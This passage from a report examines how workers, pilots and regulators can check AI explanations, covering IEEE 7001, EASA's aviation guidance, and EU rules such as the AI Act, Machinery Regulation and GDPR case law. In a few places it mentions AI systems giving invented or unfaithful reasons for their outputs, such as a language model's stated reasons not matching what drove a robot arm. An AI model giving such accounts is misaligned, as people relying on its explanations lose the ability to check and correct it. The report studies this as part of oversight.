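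In principle, the requirement of honesty rules out invented reasons, because Winfield and colleagues count information as compliant only if it is neither false nor deceptive. To apply that rule, an assessor has to activate the "why" function and also test whether the explanation it gives is faithful. The standard's drafters also debated whether systems should put their logs into context for readers, since an explanation is an interpretation and can introduce errors that aren't in the log.

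Even the yes-or-no test is less repeatable when the property is vague. In late 2021, Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design or build algorithmic systems and interviewed 22 of them about levels 1 to 3. A software engineer with 30 years' experience considered whether a design provided "accessible information", as level 1 requires, and concluded, "Nope, can't answer that question." The engineer wanted to know who the users were, what they needed to know, and whether they preferred video or text. Another participant asked how detailed the explanation at level 3 should be.

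Four of the 22 participants thought the level they were shown was appropriate for the case they discussed, eleven thought it was appropriate under certain conditions, and seven did not. The cases were a video website's content moderation and a lender's credit scoring, so engineers who build robots might answer differently. The researchers also recruited participants through their own networks and direct invitations. Still, the participants' difficulty with "accessible" is hard to avoid, because whether information is accessible depends on the reader, and an assessor who doesn't consult readers has to guess.

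A higher level isn't necessarily safer either. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanation features made people overconfident in a model, and list this among the standard's unsolved problems. For example, a builder who gets a quick, fluent answer to every question might stop watching the forklift.

IEEE 7001 leaves room for more specialised standards to include user tests. It was intended as an "umbrella" from which others could develop versions for particular fields, such as vehicles or healthcare. A version for construction could keep the "why" function as a requirement and add a test in which builders use its answers to predict the robot's next move. Checking that the robot has the function would come first because it is cheaper, and a robot that lacked it would not need the user test.

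### Explanations for pilots and air traffic controllers

Aviation guidance goes further than IEEE 7001 in describing what an explanation should do for its reader. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, is guidance for companies that will seek EASA's approval and is not yet binding. It defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an AI application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing.

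The paper separates operational explainability, for end users such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers, from development explainability, for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. EASA expects explanations to help end users anticipate the AI, understand its actions and build trust in it. Developers and investigators need explanations for more demanding purposes, including establishing how inputs cause outputs, finding the model's errors and exposing bias. In effect, engineers and authorities check whether explanations are faithful and pilots rely on those checks, which is sensible because a pilot can't run deletion tests during an approach.

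How much explanation a user needs depends on how EASA classifies the system:

| Level | Division of work | EASA's example | Explanation for the end user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The AI adds to what the person perceives, and the person decides and acts | An improved display of nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing design rules |
| 1B | The AI also helps the person choose | A recommended diversion route | Enough to support the person's decision |
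| 2A, cooperation | The AI carries out assigned tasks towards the person's goal, and the person can override it | Automatic set-up of the aircraft for an approach | Feedback on what the AI has decided and done |
| 2B, collaboration | Person and AI share a goal and can redivide the tasks as they go | A virtual co-pilot | Enough for the two to negotiate |
| 3A | The AI acts alone unless a person overrides it | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to know when to override |
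| 3B | The AI acts with no end user | A fully autonomous flight | None |

If the same scheme applied outside aviation, the software that scores circuit boards would be level 1B. The building-site robot would be closest to 2A, since it acts on its own but lets a worker guide it by hand. By September 2026, EASA (2026) had added a level 0 for AI that processes information in the background, without direct contact with a user.

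#### The objectives for operational explainability

The concept paper gives the applicant, usually the company seeking approval, ten objectives for operational explainability. For most of them, it also suggests a way to meet the objective, called an "anticipated means of compliance".

| Objective | What it covers | Anticipated means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Identifying the need for explanation for each output that matters to a task | None |
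| EXP-11 | Presenting explanations clearly and unambiguously | The user perceives the explanation correctly, can comprehend it in the context of the task, and can act on it |
| EXP-12 | Making explanations relevant, so that the user can judge whether a decision or action is appropriate | Possible contents include the AI's goal, its training context, its reasoning, the circumstances it considered, any trade-offs, and its data sources |
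| EXP-13 | Setting the level of detail | Less detail when time is short, and more for novices and people with little trust in the system |
| EXP-14 | Letting users adjust the detail where the system can be customised | A default from the designer, a setting chosen by the user, or automatic adjustment |
| EXP-15 and EXP-16 | Timing explanations and giving more on request | A choice between explaining before, during and after an action |
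| EXP-17 | Ensuring that each explanation is valid | None |
| EXP-18 | Training users to respond when the AI is outside its intended conditions or has low confidence | None |
| EXP-19 | Informing users of unsafe operating conditions in time for them to act | None |

EXP-12 is about checking the AI system's answer. Suppose a system recommends diverting to another airport because of strong crosswinds, and names the weather report it used. The pilots can look up the report, see that it is 50 minutes old, and ask for a newer one. They would have less to check if the explanation named only the crosswinds. EASA similarly notes that two pilots need to know whether they are relying on the same weather information.

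The same means of compliance suggests telling users how much weight the AI gave to each factor. For a neural network, those weights would probably come from a feature-attribution method, and the applicant would have to justify the choice of method under EXP-17, the objective on validity. EXP-17 is the objective closest to faithfulness, but it is one sentence long and sets no measure or threshold. Applicants can reuse the methods they developed for engineers, which helps only if those methods are accurate.

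EXP-13 includes questionable advice. EASA reasons that people who trust a system may accept shorter explanations, while those who don't may want more detail to build their trust. That may be what people want, but people who trust an AI too much are the most likely to accept its mistakes, and a shorter explanation gives them less chance to notice one. EASA does recognise elsewhere in the paper that some explanations should not increase trust, such as a warning that the system has malfunctioned.

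EASA says the crew should know before an AI lowers the landing gear, for example, because doing so changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, the explanation may come afterwards, when someone has time to absorb it. EASA also treats training as a form of explanation. Pilots who learn in advance how a system works can interpret its actions without a message each time, which EASA calls "latent explainability". A builder who already knows the 0.60 visibility limit has the same advantage. Training works this way only if workers understood it and remember it.

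#### Where user evaluation comes in

Of these objectives, EXP-11 comes closest to requiring user testing. Its means of compliance is that the user perceives and comprehends the explanation, which inspecting the screen can't fully establish. But EASA doesn't specify the number of participants, the questions or the pass mark. An applicant might run a simulator trial in which pilots predict the AI's next action, or might submit a human-factors expert's opinion that the wording is clear. It is unclear from the objective whether the expert's opinion would be enough.

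Older rules may still lead to tests on people. EASA keeps its existing human-factors requirements in force for AI systems, including CS 25.1302, which covers cockpit equipment on large aeroplanes. The guidance for that rule accepts trials in mock-ups and simulators as one kind of evidence. Such a trial could reveal that pilots misread an AI's explanation, but only if it includes situations in which a misreading would show. If the AI is right in every scenario, crews who simply obey it will perform as well as those who understand it.

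For level 2 systems, the paper adds an objective, HF-04, modelled on the cockpit practice of one person cross-checking another. Where procedures call for validation of the AI's decision, the AI must be able to request a check from the user, and it should give its information early enough for the user to intervene. This protects the user's opportunity to check, which workers often lack, but the requirement again concerns what the system provides, so a pilot can still confirm a decision in time without having examined it.

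### From aviation guidance to proposed rules

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that the public had three months to comment. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists the US Federal Aviation Administration, Amazon, Boeing and Thales among the members of the group that helped write the proposal. According to EASA, the notice responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

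EASA's notice NPA 2025-07 contains detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material, according to its title in the Czech aviation authority's announcement, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). An acceptable means of compliance is a method that EASA recognises in advance as sufficient, though applicants can propose another. This is the natural place for a user test, because it could specify the task, participants and evidence required without fixing one test for every aircraft.

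In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes explainability as a way to ensure that operators understand a system's limitations and can safely intervene. An applicant could test this by showing pilots a situation outside the system's limits and recording whether they take over. EASA also says the proposal would not allow safety-related AI to keep learning in service. Manufacturers would have to introduce changes through documented updates, so an airline would know when to retrain its pilots.

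The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position in the same article. It considers a system unsuitable for safety-critical work if people can't understand or track its inputs, processing and decisions. It also wants human operators to remain the only decision-makers. Read strictly, its position would exclude most neural networks, even if pilots could check their recommendations well. EASA's approach allows some opacity but limits how critical the AI's function can be.

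The rules were still at the proposal stage in September 2026, when EASA presented its work to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific. The agency had planned to issue a second notice in 2026 to connect the general framework to existing aviation regulations. Its September paper lists the 2025 notice among recent work but does not list a second. Waller's agency slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, place this rulemaking in a phase that runs until 2027.

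EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. It extends the guidance to level 3 systems and further AI techniques, and was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, reports that the draft keeps the division between operational and development explainability. In the September paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they have handled explanations, override and training, and whether the human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. An inspector could use the question about realism to request a trial with users, but the applicant could also answer it with a written argument.

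### Standards for industrial robots and for AI in general

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition has one part for robots and another for the workplaces where companies install them. The standard protects people nearby mainly by limiting what the robot can do to them, such as by stopping it, keeping it at a distance, and limiting its speed and the force of any contact. None of these safeguards requires the robot to explain its actions or the worker to understand an explanation.

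A force limit protects even someone who has completely misread the robot. But a worker who doesn't know why a robot stops may rely on it to stop where the safety system won't make it stop. Physical safeguards are separate from the protection that comes from understanding the robot. For example, the certification of Winfield and colleagues' hospital cleaning robot under an earlier edition of ISO 10218 counts towards its transparency for safety certifiers but adds nothing to its score for users.

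The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 covers "objectives and approaches for explainability" of machine-learning models and AI systems, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Principle 2 Appropriate Transparency and Explainability*, a law firm's guide that lists it alongside IEEE 7001. The specification describes methods and the purposes they can serve for different groups, including end users. A manufacturer could use it to choose between a heatmap and a counterfactual explanation, but choosing a recognised method doesn't show that workers can use the result. The guide also lists ISO/IEC 12792, which Schor and colleagues describe as a taxonomy of the information people may need about an AI system. A taxonomy can help a buyer notice that a manual omits the system's error rate, for instance, but it can't show whether a reader would understand the figure.

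In Europe, JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, has been drafting standards to support the AI Act, including on logging, transparency and human oversight. The choice between checking a system's features and checking how well people use them is especially important for human oversight. A standard can require a stop button and a display of the AI's confidence, which an assessor can confirm in minutes. It can also require evidence that operators notice when the AI is wrong and press the button in time, which requires a trial with operators and an AI that sometimes fails.

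## What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act deals more directly with explanations at work than any other law, but it leaves out many people who share tasks with AI. Nearly all its duties on explanation apply only to "high-risk" systems. These duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and on the deployer, which at work is usually the employer.

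### Which shared tasks the AI Act covers

Annex III of the Act lists purposes that can make a system high-risk. Its entry on employment covers systems that filter job applications, affect promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to personal traits, or monitor and evaluate workers. These systems all shape decisions about workers, whereas the software at Siemens helps workers make decisions about circuit boards.

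A system can also be high-risk because it is a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment under other EU law, or because it is a safety component of such a product. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", revised the definition of a safety component. Its preamble excludes AI that serves only "non-safety related aspects for quality control operations". The rules on high-risk systems would therefore almost certainly not help the Siemens inspectors. If the company bought software to rate inspectors by how often they wrongly overruled the AI, the rules would probably cover that software, because it would evaluate workers.

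Having a person make the final decision doesn't exempt a system from the rules. Software that ranks job applicants is still covered, according to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, a law firm's summary of guidance the European Commission drafted in 2026. Routine tools with little effect on anyone's rights or prospects can fall outside the rules.

| Worker and system | Do the high-risk duties apply? | Starting date |
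|---|---|---|
| Recruiter with software that ranks applicants | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Radiologist with software that marks lesions | Yes, if the device needs an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Builder beside a robot | Not directly, but the Commission must add similar requirements to machinery law | 2 August 2028 |
| Pilot with an AI that recommends diversions | Not directly, but new aviation rules must take the requirements into account | Depends on those rules |
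| Inspector with software that scores circuit boards | Almost certainly not | None |

The recruiter's date was originally 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed it because the supporting technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

If a supplier puts a system on the market before the starting date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The preamble to the Omnibus extends this exemption to new units of the same model. A private clinic could therefore buy a lesion detector in 2030 that doesn't have to meet the rules, as long as the supplier first sold that model in 2027 and hasn't changed its design significantly since. Systems intended for public authorities, however, have to comply by 2 August 2030.

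### Instructions, oversight and training

Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the deployer, here the employer, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and must state how accurate the system is and what could make it less accurate. The Siemens workers got less than this, because the warning that their system could make mistakes didn't include an error rate. But Article 13 only requires the provider to inform the employer. It doesn't require anyone to pass the information on to the workers who use the system.

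Article 13's requirements for explanations of individual outputs are weaker. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a system that gives a score with no explanation could apparently comply. The instructions have to be correct, but the article doesn't separately require each heatmap or written explanation the system generates to be faithful.

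Article 14 is about the people whom the employer assigns to oversee the system. The provider has to supply it in a form that enables them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect malfunctions
- remain aware that people tend to over-rely on such systems
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available
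- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 14 requires the provider to design and supply the system so that a person can do these things. It doesn't specify how much wrong advice an overseer should catch. An override button lets a radiologist reject wrong advice, but the radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' experiment rejected only about half of the wrong advice they received.

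Compliance with the human oversight requirement is hard to assess. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that overseers should be able to interpret outputs correctly, which a checklist of features can't establish. OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026), an overview by a Swedish union lawyer, concludes that it is not yet clear how to meet the requirement.

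Article 26(2) requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. That support could include enough time to examine each case, though the provision doesn't define the term. In data protection disputes, courts have already examined whether human oversight was real. OnLabor reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in 2023 that Uber's human review of decisions to deactivate drivers was merely symbolic.

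Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must also tell workers and their representatives under Article 26 that the workers "will be subject to the use of" the system. This clearly covers a call-centre agent evaluated by software. It is less clear whether a radiologist is "subject to" a lesion detector they use themselves. The article's notice requirement only obliges employers to tell workers about the system, not to explain how it works.

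### Machines that work near people

The Omnibus removed AI in machinery from the AI Act's direct scope, so Articles 13, 14 and 26 won't apply directly to a building-site robot. The Commission must instead add requirements to machinery law that reflect Articles 8 to 15 and a few of the provider's other duties. According to Eurogip (2026), a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, this should spare manufacturers a second assessment of the same machine.

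The Commission doesn't have to reflect Article 26 of the AI Act, so the duties to appoint competent overseers and notify workers won't carry over automatically. A 2009 EU directive on work equipment fills part of the gap by requiring employers to train the people who use the equipment and give them information they can understand.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 (Machinery Regulation)* (2023) replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. One of its ergonomic requirements comes close to a right to an explanation. Where relevant, a machine with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that works with some autonomy must communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, for example what it is going to do and why. The robot with the steel beam could meet this requirement by announcing that it will wait because it can't see behind the forklift.

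But "self-evolving" refers to machine learning, and Xu and colleagues' robot follows fixed safety rules. The requirement to explain may therefore not apply to it, even though its decision trace makes faithful explanations easy to produce. The requirement is more likely to apply to a robot arm run by a vision-language-action model, although the model's written reasons may have little effect on the arm's movements. An invented reason would arguably breach the requirement, but the regulation doesn't specify how to detect one.

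The requirement also covers only operators, meaning people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. A bricklayer who merely works within reach of the arm is an "exposed person". Manufacturers must protect exposed people from dangerous contact, but don't have to tell them the machine's planned actions.

The regulation requires something like a decision trace. If software performs a safety function in one of these self-evolving machines, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. The data are kept only to show that the machine complies, if a national authority makes a reasoned request. A builder who wants to know whether low visibility really stopped the robot has no right under this provision to see the record.

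### What makes an explanation usable

EU law is more specific about explanations when a system helps decide something about a person, such as whether to hire them. These rules give no rights to an inspector checking boards or a builder working beside a robot, but they set a legal standard for an intelligible explanation.

Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The law firm Steptoe adds in *EU AI Act Decoded* that it should give people a basis for exercising their rights. For example, a worker who loses a shift over a fatigue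 score might use the explanation to argue that a loose chest sensor caused the score.

Article 86 makes the employer responsible for the explanation. A recruiter who rejects an applicant because of a low ranking may have to explain that decision without knowing what lowered the ranking. The recruiter can then describe the AI's role truthfully ("we interviewed only the ten highest-ranked people") without explaining why the AI ranked the applicant low.

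It is unclear when workers can start using the right in Article 86. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus left the general application date of 2 August 2026 unchanged, and Article 86 isn't among the postponed parts. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so an employer could argue that nobody can use the right before then.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. According to a commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc, an adviser to the EU Court of Justice had interpreted this in an earlier case as covering both the method of calculation and the reasons for the result. The Court set out its own standard in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone company had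 refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough.

The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

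"Actually applied" in effect requires the explanation to be faithful. A plausible reason that a language model wrote afterwards, without access to the credit calculation, would not meet this requirement. The explanation the Court suggested is an answer to a what-if question, which the building-site robot can give but a heatmap can't.

Such an answer can still mislead. One about credit scores misled most of the people Xuan and colleagues interviewed. The Court decided what kind of information is intelligible in principle, but did not require the company to check whether its customers understood it.

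The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who get work through apps, such as delivery riders. They can get an explanation, in clear and plain language, of any decision that an automated system made or supported. The platform must also give them a contact person to discuss the facts and reasons behind the decision. This could help with comprehension, because a rider who has misunderstood can ask a follow-up question. A rider who asks for a review must get a written reply within two weeks. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. On that day, the Commission urged them to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

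### Checks by worker representatives

An inspector with ten seconds per board can't test whether a heatmap is faithful, but a union's expert could do it once for the whole plant by running a deletion test on a few hundred photographs. Representatives could also combine evidence from many workers, each of whom sees only part of it. At the error rate of the Siemens AI, the records of 48 inspectors who each checked 200 different boards would contain about 240 wrong verdicts. That would be enough to tell whether the mistakes cluster on one component, though someone would have to retest the boards to find them.

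Some problems with AI scoring are visible only when many workers' scores are compared. Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 call-centre workers in the UK and interviewed union representatives at eight centres for *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (2026). Workers reported unexplained drops in their scores after their employers introduced software that analyses the sentiment of calls. The representatives said these scores can change variable pay by up to 40%, and many suspected that the software penalises some accents. An agent with one low score can't confirm this, but an expert could compare the scores of agents with different accents on similar calls. Pannini and Benassi also found that many managers had a limited understanding of the scoring, so asking a manager may not help. The representatives had reason to be critical of the software, and their suspicion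 about accents hasn't been tested.

Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* (2026) proposes a public register of the algorithms that manage workers. For each algorithm, the employer would rate the importance of every input, if only as high, medium or low. If a model's factors can't be described plainly, the employer might publish pairs of similar cases that led to different results. Representatives could use these pairs to test a stated reason, much as Mayne and colleagues tested language models.

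Existing law gives workers some help in verifying AI explanations. Recital 92 of the AI Act preserves employers' other duties to inform and consult workers, and Article 2(11) allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better. The Platform Work Directive lets workers' representatives choose an expert to assist them. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay for the expert, provided that the cost is proportionate. German law also covers other employers and AI systems that don't make decisions about people. A works council is the elected body that represents a company's employees. When it has to assess the introduction or use of AI, the law treats an expert as necessary, and the employer generally pays. A German works council could therefore hire an expert to examine a circuit-board inspection system that the AI Act's high-risk rules don't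 cover.

In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026), Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers need to bargain over a system's introduction and design, because representatives who learn about it shortly before installation have no real influence. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consultation with workers improved job quality while keeping the productivity gains. The sample is small, and improved job quality isn't evidence that anyone checked a system's explanations.

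#### Cost and trade secrets

Employers can object that expert reviews are expensive, especially for small firms and for software that changes every month. In the preamble to the Omnibus, EU legislators likewise cite the burden on smaller companies as a reason for weakening the duty to make staff competent with AI. One review by the supplier, shared among its customers, would cost each of them less, though it could miss problems caused by a particular factory's cameras or lighting.

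The other objection is that an explanation could reveal trade secrets. The employer may not have the model's code, which usually belongs to the supplier. Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrecy, and the Court held that a company can't automatically refuse an explanation on that ground. A company that considers the information protected must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. Privacy International suggests a similar compromise for collective agreements, which would give representatives confidential access where necessary.

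Secrecy is also a weaker objection to tests that don't reveal the code. An expert who submits edited photographs, for example, sees only the resulting scores. Someone who submitted enough photographs could train a copy of the model, so a supplier might reasonably limit the number or supervise the test, but refusing a few hundred would be harder to justify.

#### The proposed Quality Jobs Act

The Commission plans to propose wider rules in its Quality Jobs Act. As of 9 December 2026, only leaked drafts were public, and the Commission was due to present the text on 15 December. *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (Euronews, 2026) reports that one draft would prohibit algorithms from firing workers and let unions request reviews of flawed systems, with compensation for harm. *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that drafts would also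 ban employers from using AI on brain data to assess workers' cognitive abilities or monitor their mental state. Possible exceptions include monitoring fatigue in high-risk settings.

A union's right to request a review could become the closest thing in general EU employment law to a collective check of an AI system. Its value would depend on whether the reviewer could test the system or only read the supplier's documents, and on whether it covered tools that advise workers as well as tools that manage them. The text can still change before the Commission adopts it, and the European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on it. California's SB 947 takes a different approach by requiring human oversight when employers fire or discipline workers, as Kobie reported in *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026). It relies on a person to corroborate the system's output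 instead of on the system's explanation.

### Whether the law requires a comprehension test

None of the EU laws described here expressly requires anyone to test whether a worker has understood an AI system's explanation. In 2026, the Omnibus moved the AI Act further from requiring such a test. Article 4 had required providers and employers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". An employer can apparently comply by offering a suitable course, even if nobody checks what the staff learned.

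Article 26 is stricter for high-risk systems, because an overseer must actually have the necessary competence. An employer could use test results as evidence of this, and an authority investigating an accident might ask why there were none. But a training certificate might also be accepted, and the article sets no pass mark. The technical standards that support the Act could specify what evidence of understanding is sufficient.

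To meet the Machinery Regulation's "in a comprehensible manner" requirement, a manufacturer can choose between a trial with users and an expert's opinion, much as an applicant can under EASA's guidance. If the expert is wrong, the mistake may go unnoticed until a builder misunderstands the machine and steps the wrong way.

The law can require tests of people as well as machines, as it does in aviation. Airline pilots in the EU must pass a theory examination and then a practical skill test before they may fly a new type of aircraft. Those examinations already cover automated systems such as the autopilot, and could also cover an AI co-pilot.
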